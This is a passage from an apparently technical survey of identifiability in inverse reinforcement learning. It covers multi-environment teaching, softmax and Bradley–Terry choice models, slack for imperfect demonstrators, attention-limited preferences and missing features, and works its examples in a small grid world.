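To prove this, take a vector in V₂ that lies outside V₁ and subtract its projection onto V₁. The remainder, u, is perpendicular to everything in V₁. For any difference vector x from the first environment,

(w⋆ + εu)·x = w⋆·x,

so moving the weights along u changes no comparison there, however large ε is. But u is not perpendicular to all of V₂, so some true comparison x′ in the second environment has u·x′ ≠ 0. Reverse u if necessary so that u·x′ is negative. Any ε larger than w⋆·x′/|u·x′| then reverses that comparison.

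For example, suppose the first environment has only white rooms. Every difference vector is a multiple of (1, 0), so u = (0, 1), and feedback there gives no information about w₁. In a second environment, layout A, the detour's return under the true weights is 0.193 higher than the shortcut's. Raising w₁ by more than 0.193/0.9 ≈ 0.214 makes the shortcut's return higher. The weights (−1, −3.7) therefore pass every test in the white rooms but lead to the wrong route in A.

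Larian and colleagues illustrate the theorem with their pair of grids, but the pair doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Each grid's difference vectors already span both colours, as those of layouts A and B do, so no direction is missing. The consistent sets differ because optimal behaviour gives different inequalities in each grid. Unlimited comparisons in a single layout can remove that kind of ambiguity, as they do in the six-cell grid, but not the kind in the theorem.

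### Choosing environments, then feedback

A teacher who knows the true weights and has many environments must decide which ones to use. Larian and colleagues propose an algorithm, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT), that extends the set-cover approach from one environment to several. It tries to use as few environments as possible and then as few pieces of feedback as possible within them.

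1. For each training environment, list the difference vectors that any available demonstration, comparison, correction or emergency stop would produce. Merge the lists and delete duplicates.
2. Choose the environment that supplies the most vectors still missing. Repeat until the chosen environments can supply the whole merged list.
3. Within those environments, choose the piece of feedback that supplies the most vectors still missing. Repeat until none are missing.

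The merged list leaves out duplicates but keeps half-spaces that others imply. The paper discards these only when it plots the consistent sets of its sampled layouts. As a result, HSCOT can use environments it doesn't need. Suppose four layouts have white routes of 5, 7, 8 and 9 rooms, and the only feedback available is one walk from the start in each. Every walk produces a half-space that no other walk does, so HSCOT uses all four layouts. But the half-spaces from the layouts with 7-room and 8-room routes imply the other two.

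Larian and colleagues tested HSCOT in two domains, with 50 environments in each. GridWorld has 6 × 6 grids with varying layouts. In LavaMiniGrid, four features measure distance to the goal, contact with lava, closeness to lava and the penalty for each step. They held out 10 environments from teaching and repeated the procedure with 10 random seeds. The learner recovered a reward with Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method, and they scored the learner by its regret, or average policy loss, in the held-out environments. The baseline, uniform teaching, drew the same number of feedback items at random from all the training environments.

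HSCOT had zero regret in GridWorld with every kind of feedback and close to zero in LavaMiniGrid, while uniform teaching did worse throughout. In the paper's maps of individual LavaMiniGrid environments, emergency stops left an average regret of 0.188, compared with zero for the other kinds of feedback.

The table gives the average number of environments each method used.

| Feedback | GridWorld: HSCOT | GridWorld: uniform | LavaMiniGrid: HSCOT | LavaMiniGrid: uniform |
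|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

Uniform teaching used more environments than HSCOT in every case and still had higher regret, so visiting many environments doesn't make up for failing to choose them well. However, HSCOT chooses both the environments and the feedback within them, while uniform teaching chooses neither, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of environments. It also has no baseline that chooses feedback carefully in a single environment, which would directly test whether one is enough.

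The paper also reports that HSCOT covers the whole list of constraints while uniform teaching covers a small fraction. HSCOT runs until it has covered the list, so its full coverage is guaranteed. Uniform teaching's low coverage is a poor measure of how much ambiguity remains, because many of the constraints it misses may be redundant.

### An observer who designs the environments

HSCOT needs a teacher who knows the weights. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) instead consider an observer who doesn't know the reward but can choose the environments and watch an optimal agent in each. An experimental psychologist who rebuilds a mouse's maze is in roughly this position.

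They give every state its own reward and assume that tasks never end, so no experiment can reveal the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them. They call this representational unidentifiability and prove that no other ambiguity remains in every environment. Shaping is not a remaining ambiguity because no fixed reward on states alone can reproduce it in every environment. The zero reward still fits every experiment, so an algorithm has to assume that the agent prefers some states to others.

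The remaining ambiguity is experimental, and an observer who can impose any transitions can reduce it as far as she likes with a two-stage method.

In the first environment, she pairs up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can test every pair at once, and she pairs the higher-reward states again in the next. After about log₂ d environments, where d is the number of states, only the state with the highest reward remains. The same procedure finds the state with the lowest reward.

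In the second stage, the best and worst states become traps that the agent can't leave. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Staying is better exactly when

R(s) ≥ αR_min + (1 − α)R_max.

The observer halves the range of α after each answer to find the point where the agent switches. For example, if the best state is worth 10, the worst is worth 0 and this one is worth 1, the agent prefers to stay unless the chance of reaching the best state is above 10%.

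The number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error allowed on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, it is about 30. The number is small because the observer sees the agent's choice in every state of each environment. An observer who saw one trajectory at a time would need many more observations.

Few observers can impose arbitrary transitions, so Amin and Singh also study a restricted list of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of possible rewards, whichever of those rewards is true. If the best strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume with n environments, the greedy algorithm comes within ε of that volume after n ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the initial volume. When ε is 1% of V, it therefore needs at most about 4.6n environments.

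They tested this on 10 × 10 mazes in which the observer could only place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had a reward of 0. They measured the largest error in any cell's estimated reward, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the lowest error they found was above 5, even after trying 100 different mazes and several settings of Ng and Russell's penalty. After 25 mazes, the error was 0.27 for the greedy algorithm and 0.97 for the better of two random methods. Because 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller reward, only the greedy algorithm could reliably separate the cells with a reward of 1 from those with 0. The program approximated the greedy choice by sampling 10 mazes at each step, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

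*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability* treats the agent as a subject to experiment on. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that has to work with the agent while inferring the reward. The learner commits to a policy, and the agent, which knows the reward, responds. In one task, the two share a cart in a maze. The learner decides which doors to unlock and the agent decides which way to push, so the learner's policy sets the agent's transitions.

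Their Theorem 2 states that if the agent responds optimally and the learner can create any transitions it likes, some single environment identifies the reward up to scale and a constant. With three or more states, that environment must make the agent exactly indifferent between some actions. This is because the rewards that differ from the true one only in scale and a constant form a set with no interior, and half-spaces can intersect in such a set only if the true reward lies on some of their boundaries.

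With two colours, a white route could have seven rooms with probability 0.597 and eight rooms otherwise. Its expected return under (−1, −4) is then −5.41, exactly the same as the shortcut's. If an environment contains two such junctions, what the learner finds out depends on how the agent breaks ties. If the agent goes round at one and cuts through grey at the other, w₁/w₀ must be exactly 4. If it goes round at both, the learner finds out only that the ratio is at least 4.

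The theorem also depends on a probability that the learner can't calculate without already knowing the reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues conclude in a corollary that the theorem is more useful for checking a guess than for finding the reward. To learn from scratch, their algorithm picks a reward that fits all the responses so far, plays its part of the best joint policy for that reward, and adds the half-spaces from the partner's response. In simulations with optimal partners, its regret fell within a few episodes to well below that of a learner that had seen only the first response. In tests with partners that choose better actions more often but not always, more trajectories from the same environment still improved the estimate, but trajectories from new environments improved it much more.

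### When behaviour is softmax

The identification results so far assume optimal behaviour, which shows only which action is best. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) instead assumes an agent that values randomness as well as reward. The agent follows the softmax rule, taking each action with probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/λ), where λ measures how much it values randomness and Q includes the value it places on randomness. Every action then has positive probability, and the probabilities show how much better one action is than another.

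If the observer knows λ and the policy exactly, their Theorem 1 gives every reward that fits:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × expected v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. The v terms have the form of potential-based shaping. One softmax policy therefore leaves |S| unknown numbers, one for each state, where an optimal policy leaves a cone. If the features can't express any shaping, nothing is left unknown. The two colours in the six-cell grid can't, so a single softmax policy there identifies both weights and even their scale.

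With a separate reward for every state-action pair, a wrong v is harmless in the original environment but not in a new one. In the six-cell grid with weights (−1, −4), giving the bottom-right cell a potential of 5 makes the reward for moving down from the top-right cell −1 + 4.5 = 3.5. If a wall then blocks that move, a learner using this reward bumps into the wall forever and expects a return of 35. Its true return is −10, while the shortcut would return −5.41.

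A second environment can determine v. Write v′, π′ and γ′ for the second agent's value function, policy and discount factor. Both agents have the same reward, so setting the two formulas equal gives

λ log π(a | s) − λ log π′(a | s) = [v′(s) − γ′ × expected v′(s′)] − [v(s) − γ × expected v(s′)],

where each expectation uses its own environment's transitions. This is a system of |S||A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the right-hand side can be zero everywhere only when v or v′ is constant. Their Theorem 2 says that two such environments identify the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping: identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can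 turn the same reward into the same shaped reward.

Two discount factors can do the job of two layouts. Suppose the six-cell grid has no exit, and the observer watches a patient agent and an impatient one. Setting the right-hand side to zero and rearranging gives

v(s) − v′(s) = expected value of γv(s′) − γ′v′(s′) after action a.

The left side doesn't depend on a, so the right side must be the same for every action. One action leaves the agent in place against a wall, and another moves it to a neighbouring cell, so γv − γ′v′ must be equal in neighbouring cells and therefore constant. Then v − v′ equals the same constant, and because γ and γ′ differ, v must be constant too. Observing the two agents therefore identifies the reward of every state-action pair up to a constant.

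A deadline can also replace the second environment. With few moves left, an agent gives little weight to where it will end up, so changes in its policy over time separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in a deterministic environment if the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every state within d moves, and has at least d + 1 moves in total. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know the reward at the deadline. In the grid without an exit, an agent that starts in the top-right cell needs four moves.

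All of this requires accurate probabilities for actions the agent rarely takes. With λ = 0.1, the agent takes an action worth 1 less than the best one e⁻¹⁰ times as often, or about once for every 22,000 times it takes the best action. As λ approaches zero, the softmax agent becomes optimal and the extra information disappears from any record of realistic length. If the environments are similar, the linear equations also amplify small errors in the estimated probabilities into large errors in the reward.

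## Imperfect demonstrators, noisy comparisons and missing features

When each action or answer is treated as an exact half-space constraint on the weights, one suboptimal action by a demonstrator or one wrong answer to a comparison excludes the true weights, and no later evidence can restore them.

Suppose the true weights in the six-cell grid are (−1, −4). The agent's walk from the top-right cell narrows the possible weights to the usual 21-degree wedge. In a second demonstration, the agent starts in the bottom-left cell and bumps into the wall once before going up to the exit. An observer who treats this path as optimal infers that 2.71w₀ ≥ 1.9w₀, so w₀ ≥ 0. The wedge requires w₀ ≤ 0, so only its edge, the ray through (0, −1), remains. With weights on that edge, wandering forever earns the same reward as the detour. If the agent also cuts through the grey cell once from the bottom-middle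 cell, the observer adds the constraint w₁ ≥ w₀, and only the zero vector remains.

A wrong comparison can rule out the true reward without any such warning. The shortcut and the seven-cell white route are almost equally good, so a person could easily misjudge them. If she wrongly prefers the shortcut but answers correctly about the six-cell and eight-cell routes, the learner infers that grey is between 3.195 and 3.786 times as bad as white. This range excludes the true ratio of 4, even though the three answers are consistent with each other.

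More data makes it more likely that an error rules out the true weights. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the probability that the true weights fit all the answers to 100 comparisons is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To allow for errors, an observer can loosen the inequalities or model how the errors arise.

### Allowing each demonstrator some slack

Kim and colleagues don't assume that any demonstrator is optimal. For each demonstrator k, the observer declares a number ε_k, an upper bound on his shortfall, which is the difference between the best possible return and his own. She keeps every reward r that satisfies

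(max over d of r·d) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k,

where d_k is his occupancy measure and d runs over the occupancy measures of all policies. With ε_k = 0, this is the normal cone again. The certificate of optimality changes in only one place. The numbers v(s) must still be upper bounds on what any policy can achieve, but their average over the starting states, times 1 − γ, may now exceed r·d_k by up to ε_k. The same v serves all the demonstrators, so each new one adds a single linear inequality.

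The slack ε is meaningful only if the scale of the rewards is fixed, because halving every reward also halves every shortfall. Kim and colleagues use non-negative rewards that sum to 1. For the grid, it is simpler to scale the two weights so that their absolute values sum to 1 and to measure ε in ordinary return. This scaling turns (−1, −4) into (−0.2, −0.8).

Suppose one demonstrator always takes the shortcut from the top-right cell. His return is −1.082 and the detour's is −0.819, so his shortfall is 0.263. If the observer declares exactly this shortfall, she learns that grey is at most 4 times as bad as white, because at any higher ratio his shortfall would be more than 0.263. An optimal demonstrator shows that the ratio is at least 2.539 but sets no upper limit. Together, the two demonstrators leave ratios between 2.539 and 4, so a mistake of known size can rule out rewards that are consistent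 with optimal behaviour.

A new demonstrator shrinks the set of rewards exactly when his declared ε is smaller than his largest shortfall across the rewards still in the set. After the optimal demonstrator has narrowed the set, the shortcut's largest shortfall is 0.9, at the weights (0, −1), so a demonstrator who takes the shortcut rules out some weights if his ε is below 0.9.

Finding that largest shortfall requires a search over the whole set. Kim and colleagues therefore also give a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary:

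ε < α/|Z|.

Here Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of discounted time that the new demonstrator spends outside Z. The proof uses the reward that gives 1/|Z| to every pair in Z and 0 to the rest. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the new one falls short of optimal by α/|Z|, so his constraint excludes this reward. The condition is demanding, since if earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of his discounted time elsewhere, ε must be below 0.004.

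### Recovering the set without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues want to recover rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal, without observing that policy. They measure failure by the gap, which is the most that policy falls short of optimal under any reward left in the set. They prove two bounds on the gap, both assuming that no declared ε is too small.

Theorem 3.6 is useful when the demonstrators are close to optimal. For any weighted average of the demonstrators, the gap is at most the average ε plus the sum of the absolute differences between the average's occupancy measure and the optimal one.

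Theorem 3.7 replaces closeness with coverage. Take any bad reward r̃, meaning one under which the optimal policy d⋆ falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires some demonstrator k and some reward r′, under which d⋆ is optimal, such that

- his shortfall under r′ is within δ of his limit ε_k;
- moving from r′ to r̃ increases the lead of d⋆ over him.

His shortfall under r̃ is the sum of three terms: the shortfall of d⋆ under r̃, which exceeds δ; the increase in the lead, which is positive; and his shortfall under r′, which is at least ε_k − δ. The total exceeds ε_k, so his constraint excludes r̃. If every bad reward has such a demonstrator, the gap is at most δ.

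In the grid, two poor demonstrators are enough to identify the true weights if their shortfalls are declared. One takes the shortcut, with a shortfall of 0.263, which implies that grey cells are at most 4 times as bad as white ones. The other wanders among the white cells forever, with a shortfall of 1.181. This implies that grey cells are at least 4 times as bad, because if white cells were relatively worse, wandering would have a larger shortfall. Neither demonstrator behaves anything like an optimal agent, but the declared shortfalls provide information about magnitudes that optimal behaviour doesn't.

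Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, which a demonstrator uses only if he knows about them. They declared ε = 0.1 for every demonstrator and averaged the results over 20 random maps. The table gives the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward. The baseline is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one reward to all the demonstrations.

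| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator k knows portals 1 to k | Slack | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Demonstrator k knows only portal k | Slack | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knows one portal, none of them is close to optimal even at the end, but the slack method still learns most of what matters.

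They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. They tested whether the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. With the slack method, it did so 63.7% of the time after one demonstrator and 75.2% after five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

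The slack constraints may not fully explain the method's success. The method also selects its reward by contrast with a bad baseline, which the maximum-entropy method does not have. In the arithmetic task, the baseline writes the placeholder on every line, so the contrast picks out the lines that the demonstrators got right.

In the portal grid, ε = 0.1 is a loose limit. Rewards there are non-negative and time shares sum to 1, so no shortfall can exceed the largest single reward. Every reward function that gives no pair more than 0.1 thus satisfies the constraints, whatever the demonstrators do. With 2,000 pairs, the average reward is only 0.0005. The constraints matter mainly because the selection rule favours rewards concentrated on a few pairs.

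### When the declared slack is wrong

The observer rarely knows exactly how far a demonstrator falls short of optimal. The table shows how her conclusion changes with the shortfall she declares for the demonstrator who takes the shortcut, when she also has an optimal demonstrator.

| Declared ε | Remaining ratios of grey to white |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.539 only |
| 0.1 | 2.539 to 2.98 |
| 0.263 (correct) | 2.539 to 4 |
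| 0.5 | 2.539 to 6.96 |
| 0.9 or more | 2.539 upwards, no limit |

Declaring too much slack wastes information but keeps the true weights in the set, whereas declaring too little excludes them, and the observer may not notice. At ε = 0.1 the set looks reasonable, and every reward in its interior still produces the right policy in this grid. The mistake would become visible only in a new layout, such as one where the white route has seven cells.

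Errors in several declarations can also produce an obvious contradiction. If the observer understates the shortfalls of the shortcut and the wandering by 10%, no weights remain. Overstating both by 10% leaves ratios from about 3.5 to 4.2.

When the shortfalls are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values of ε and lowering them gradually while watching validation performance and constraint violations. In the example in the table, neither check would help her stop at the right value, because the constraints stay satisfiable down to zero and performance in the original grid doesn't fall while the set has an interior. Kim and colleagues don't vary ε in either of their experiments, so the results don't show how sensitive the method is to a bad choice.

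### Estimating the set from samples

An observer also has to estimate occupancy measures from a limited number of trajectories. Kim and colleagues credit Metelli and colleagues, in papers from 2021 and 2023, with explicitly treating estimation of the feasible set as a statistical problem and analysing how many samples it requires. Later papers relaxed the requirement that the learner can query a simulator at any state-action pair, or analysed fixed datasets.

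When the transitions are known, a short calculation gives a sufficient number of trajectories. Suppose the observer estimates d_k by averaging the discounted time shares over N independent trajectories, and let t be the largest error in any entry. Since the rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, her error in r·d_k is at most t for every reward at once. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each of the |S||A| entries, shows that the error is at most t with probability at least 1 − δ if

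N ≥ ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2t²).

With 2,000 pairs, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 565 trajectories. The number of pairs matters little because it appears inside a logarithm, but halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. If the observer adds t to each ε, she keeps every reward that the exact constraints would keep.

Stopping each trajectory after H steps leaves out a share γᴴ of the discounted time, so she should add that share to ε as well. In the portal experiment, γ = 0.95 and H = 40, so the share is 0.129, which alone exceeds the declared slack of 0.1. The experiment used 100 trajectories per demonstrator, for which the calculation guarantees accuracy only to within 0.24. The real sampling error was probably much smaller, because the calculation doesn't account for how little time an agent spends at most of the pairs.

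Estimating unknown transitions adds an error that grows with the planning horizon. If the estimated distribution over next states is off by 0.01 in total variation at every state-action pair, a policy's normalised return can be off by up to 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ), or 0.19 at γ = 0.95. Demonstrations also contain no evidence about where untried actions lead. Kim and colleagues' offline algorithm enforces the upper-bound condition only at recorded pairs, so it can accept rewards that the exact constraints would exclude.

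### Modelling noisy choices

Slack limits the total cost of a demonstrator's mistakes without saying which mistakes are likely. A choice model assigns a probability to every action. The softmax model from the previous section makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

π(a | s) is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)).

Here β is the inverse of the earlier λ, so a larger β means a more consistent agent.

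Kang proves that two traditions use this same model under different names. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the agent values unpredictability. At β = 1, it chooses probabilities q to maximise

Σ qₐQ(s, a) − Σ qₐ log qₐ.

Setting the derivative to zero under the condition that the probabilities sum to 1 makes qₐ proportional to e^Q(s, a), and the maximum is log Σ e^Q(s, a). This soft maximum replaces the ordinary maximum when the agent plans:

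Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected value of log Σ_b e^Q(s′, b).

Economists instead assume that the agent always takes the best option, but that each option comes with a random shock, a bonus or penalty that only the agent sees. Kang shows that if these shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with unit scale and mean zero, both accounts give the same Q-values and policy. An observer therefore can't tell from recorded behaviour whether an agent randomises on purpose or responds to circumstances the observer can't see. The agent makes no mistakes in either account. A model of an agent that plans as if it will act optimally but then makes mistakes would use the ordinary Q-function, as in the Bayesian method described earlier.

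The likelihood of the soft model has a close connection to slack. The log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is now the soft maximum. Adding these terms along a path with discounting makes the V terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, which leaves

discounted log-likelihood = w·μ_E − average of V over the starting states,

where μ_E holds the demonstrator's feature counts. Apart from its sign, this is his shortfall with the soft maximum in place of the ordinary one. The maximum-entropy method adds up these quantities over all demonstrators and maximises the total, while Kim and colleagues put a separate limit on each.

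When the fit uses a total over all demonstrators, many poor ones can outweigh a good one. Suppose there are two actions, and one demonstrator picks the better action 99% of the time while two others always pick the worse one. If all three have the same fixed β, the fitted reward favours the worse action. If each demonstrator instead has its own slack ε, the poor ones get ε = 1 and rule out no rewards, while the good one gets ε = 0.01 and rules out almost all rewards that favour the worse action. Kim and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that a maximum-entropy fit can stay wrong by a constant amount even when their own bound is close to zero.

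They prove a similar result for rewards fitted to rankings, but their counterexample gives the slack method more information, namely that one demonstrator is optimal. The ranking method gets only a comparison showing that this demonstrator beats the worst one, and no comparison between him and the demonstrators in the middle.

### What answer frequencies reveal

The Bradley–Terry model applies the softmax rule to two trajectories. If x is the difference vector of ξ and ξ′, a person prefers ξ with probability

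p = σ(βw·x) = 1/(1 + e^(−βw·x)).

Solving for the reward difference gives log(p/(1 − p)) = βw·x. The frequency of noisy answers therefore gives the size of w·x, whereas an error-free answer gives only its sign.

Take the two comparisons that described the grid's wedge exactly, detour against shortcut and direct exit against a bump into the wall. Without noise, they leave all 21 degrees, however often the observer asks them. With noise at β = 1 and true weights (−1, −4), people prefer the detour 78.8% of the time and the direct exit 69.2% of the time. The log-odds are 1.315 and 0.81, so

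2.2851w₀ − 0.9w₁ = 1.315 and −0.81w₀ = 0.81.

The only solution is w₀ = −1 and w₁ = −4. In general, if β is known and the difference vectors span the feature space, the frequencies identify w, including its scale. If β is unknown but the same for every question, they identify βw, which still gives w₁/w₀ = 4.

This requires the observer to repeat each question many times. With 1,000 answers to each question, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 3.7 to 4.3. Two error-free answers about the seven-cell and eight-cell routes gave nearly the same range.

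Noise also makes it much harder to learn from a comparison of those two routes. People with β = 1 prefer the seven-cell route to the shortcut only 54.8% of the time, so it takes about 290 answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability.

### The likelihood and its curvature

An observer with many different comparisons can fit all of them at once. Let xᵢ be the feature counts of the trajectory preferred in comparison i minus those of its alternative, and set β = 1. The log-likelihood is

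L(w) = Σᵢ log σ(w·xᵢ).

The Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of −L is

H(w) = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, where pᵢ = σ(w·xᵢ).

In any direction u the curvature is Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(u·xᵢ)², which is never negative, so any local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum. If the difference vectors span the feature space, the curvature is positive in every direction and there is at most one best fit. For large samples, the inverse of H approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights. A comparison adds most to the curvature when its answer is uncertain, since p(1 − p) is largest at one half, and when its difference vector is long. If no comparison varies in some direction, the curvature there is zero and the data do not determine the weights in that direction.

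A best fit may not exist if the answers contain no errors. When some w satisfies all the half-spaces strictly, doubling w makes every answer more probable, so the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) avoids this by limiting the length of w. It also requires the weights to sum to zero, because when every option has its own feature, adding a constant to all the weights leaves the comparisons unchanged. That requirement would exclude (−1, −4) in the two-colour grid, where it is unnecessary because comparisons identify both weights.

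With n comparisons and k features, Zhu and colleagues bound the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖ŵ − w⋆‖_Σ ≤ C × √((k + log(1/δ))/n), where Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The squared norm on the left is the average of ((ŵ − w⋆)·xᵢ)², so the bound limits the typical error in predicting reward differences within the compared pairs. Halving that error takes about four times as many answers. A version of the bound for trajectories uses differences between their summed features.

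The form of the bound comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. At the true weights, the slope of the average log-likelihood is an average of n independent errors with mean zero, so its size is about √(k/n) in the matching norm. If p(1 − p) is at least c for every comparison and every allowed w, the log-likelihood curves enough that its peak is at most about (2/c)√(k/n) from the true weights. If reward differences can be as large as 10, c is about 0.000045, so the constant 2/c is about 44,000.

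A small error on the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which a learner that plans with ŵ has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The reward of a rarely compared option is poorly estimated, and the learner may choose that option because the estimate is too high. Zhu and colleagues also show that a pessimistic learner, which discounts options that the data represent poorly, has a loss that shrinks at the same rate as the error bound, provided the data meet a coverage condition. With noisy comparisons, the weights within a given Σ-distance of ŵ take the place of the consistent set. They form an ellipsoid, stretched in the directions that the comparisons cover badly.

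### When the choice model is wrong

Frequencies reveal magnitudes only if the observer knows how reward differences produce errors. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the single β with a multiplier for each question z:

log-odds of the answer = η_z + β_z × (reward difference).

Here β_z measures how much attention people give to the difference that matters, and η_z is a default, such as a preference for the longer or more confident of two answers. People may split evenly because the two options are equally good or because one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a tie.

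Xing proves that choice frequencies alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults. If the defaults η_z are unrestricted, any reward function fits any set of frequencies for some choice of η_z. Even when every η_z is zero, any reward function that agrees with the majority on each pair fits, because some non-negative β_z reproduces the observed log-odds.

For a linear reward, agreeing with the majority on a question restricts the weights to a half-space. An observer who can rule out defaults but can't assume anything about attention therefore learns only that the weights lie in the cone where these half-spaces intersect. In the grid, the frequencies of 78.8% and 69.2% would leave the same 21-degree wedge as two error-free answers. An even split would give her no constraint, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model it would imply w·x = 0.

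Assuming equal attention can be worse than ignoring the magnitudes. In an example by Xing, options A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice the difference between B and C but barely notice the others, so the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, with ε small. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, so the three half-spaces alone give the correct order. But with equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of about 2.67ε and B about 3.33ε, so it ranks B first.

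An observer can test for this problem by checking whether the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Here, the log-odds of A over B and B over C add up to 6ε, but the log-odds of A over C are only ε, so no single set of scores reproduces the data. Data that pass this test can still produce the wrong reward. If people favour each option according to its length, for example, the log-odds can be consistent, but the fitted reward will include a reward for length.

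Xing ran the test on 15,001 decisive votes covering 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The inconsistent part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single score for each model, but not strong evidence that attention is the cause, since combining votes from different people and prompts can also produce cycles. The misfit was also small, and the result weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side.

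A second dataset gives more direct evidence that β varies. When 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, the slope relating the true difference to the log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. They also answered faster when the difference was larger, taking 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Response times could therefore help distinguish a close comparison from one where people missed the difference, which is information a single answer lacks. However, this was a perceptual task, not a judgement of value.

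People sometimes can't rank two options. A passenger may find one drive safer and another faster without having a fixed exchange rate between safety and speed. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for this case, and researchers often discard such pairs. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people answer "incomparable" and learn a separate reward for each objective. They prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their requirements for handling these answers has a negative log-likelihood that is convex in the differences between the options. Without convexity, a local optimum is no longer guaranteed to be the best fit.

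### Features the learner lacks

Slack and choice models both assume that the learner has the right features. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study a learner that sees only Aφ(s), where the matrix A might select some of the true features and drop the rest. They scale the true weights w⋆ to length 1 and define the teaching risk as

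ρ = max of w⋆·v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1.

ρ is the length of the part of w⋆ that the learner can't see. If the learner matches a demonstrator's visible feature counts exactly, the difference between their true returns is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature counts. If the visible counts differ by less than ε, the bound grows by ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches a vector perpendicular to the invisible directions.

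In the grid, the weights (−1, −4) scaled to unit length are about (−0.243, −0.970). A learner that sees only grey has a teaching risk of 0.243. It can match the detour's grey count of zero by wandering forever among the white cells, which lowers its reward by 5.90 in the original units. A learner that sees only white has a teaching risk of 0.970. It can match the detour's white count of 4.0951 while spending the rest of its time in the grey cell, which lowers its reward by 23.6.

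Under these conditions, the optimal policy may not be the best one to demonstrate. Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling, and a learner that sees only whether the agent is in the middle cell. The optimal agent heads for the right end. Heading for the left end gives the same visible counts, so the learner may do that instead. If the teacher goes to the middle and then alternates between the cells worth 0 and 0.5, the worst the learner can do is alternate between those worth 0 and −0.5.

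The teacher can also reveal features, for example by adding a sensor to a robot. Haug and colleagues' algorithm always reveals the feature that most reduces the teaching risk. Across 100 random 20 × 20 grids, it did much better than revealing features at random, and almost as well as a method that simulated the learner's training with each available feature before choosing one. Computing the risk requires the true weights, so a learner can't compute it for itself.

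The learner can't always tell from the demonstrations that it is missing a feature. Proposition 1 in the same paper states that, if the teaching risk is positive, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal for every reward in the learner's features. That mismatch could reveal the problem, but the proof assumes that the possible feature counts form a region with a smooth boundary. In a finite problem the region is a polytope, and the claim can fail at a corner. For example, the detour is optimal for the learner that sees only grey whenever grey has a negative weight, so the demonstrations fit a reward it can express.

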